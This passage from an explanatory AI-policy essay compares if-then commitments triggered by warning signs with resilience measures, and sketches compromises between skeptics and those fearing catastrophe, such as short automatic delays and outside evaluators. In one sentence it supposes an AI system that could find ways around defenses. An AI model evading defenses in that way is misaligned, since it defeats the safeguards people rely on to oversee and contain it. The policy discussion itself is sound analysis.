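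A expects to need the if-then plan's expensive measures only if the assumption of slow progress fails or the warning sign gives a false alarm, while resilience costs money from the start. Resilience would also do much less against an AI system that could find ways around the defenses.

Some measures are useful now and would also help if a model became much more dangerous. Protecting models from theft helps against criminals today and would be essential in that case. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities so they can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

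### What each side could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer resilience, but Narayanan would also regulate AI systems that build their own successors. People with high estimates of catastrophe want broader limits. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability, mainly to reduce existential risk. The two sides could still agree on incident reporting, better defenses, outside evaluators and a commitment to act if AI research becomes automated.

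A skeptic and someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% would find it harder to agree on what the trigger should do. The skeptic could accept a short, automatic delay while outsiders examine the evidence, since the delay would do little harm if the alarm were false. The more worried person would want development to stay on hold until the developer shows that continuing is safe. A compromise could start with the short delay and extend it if the outside evaluators find a second warning sign, but both sides would have to agree on that sign before anyone knew what the evaluators had found.
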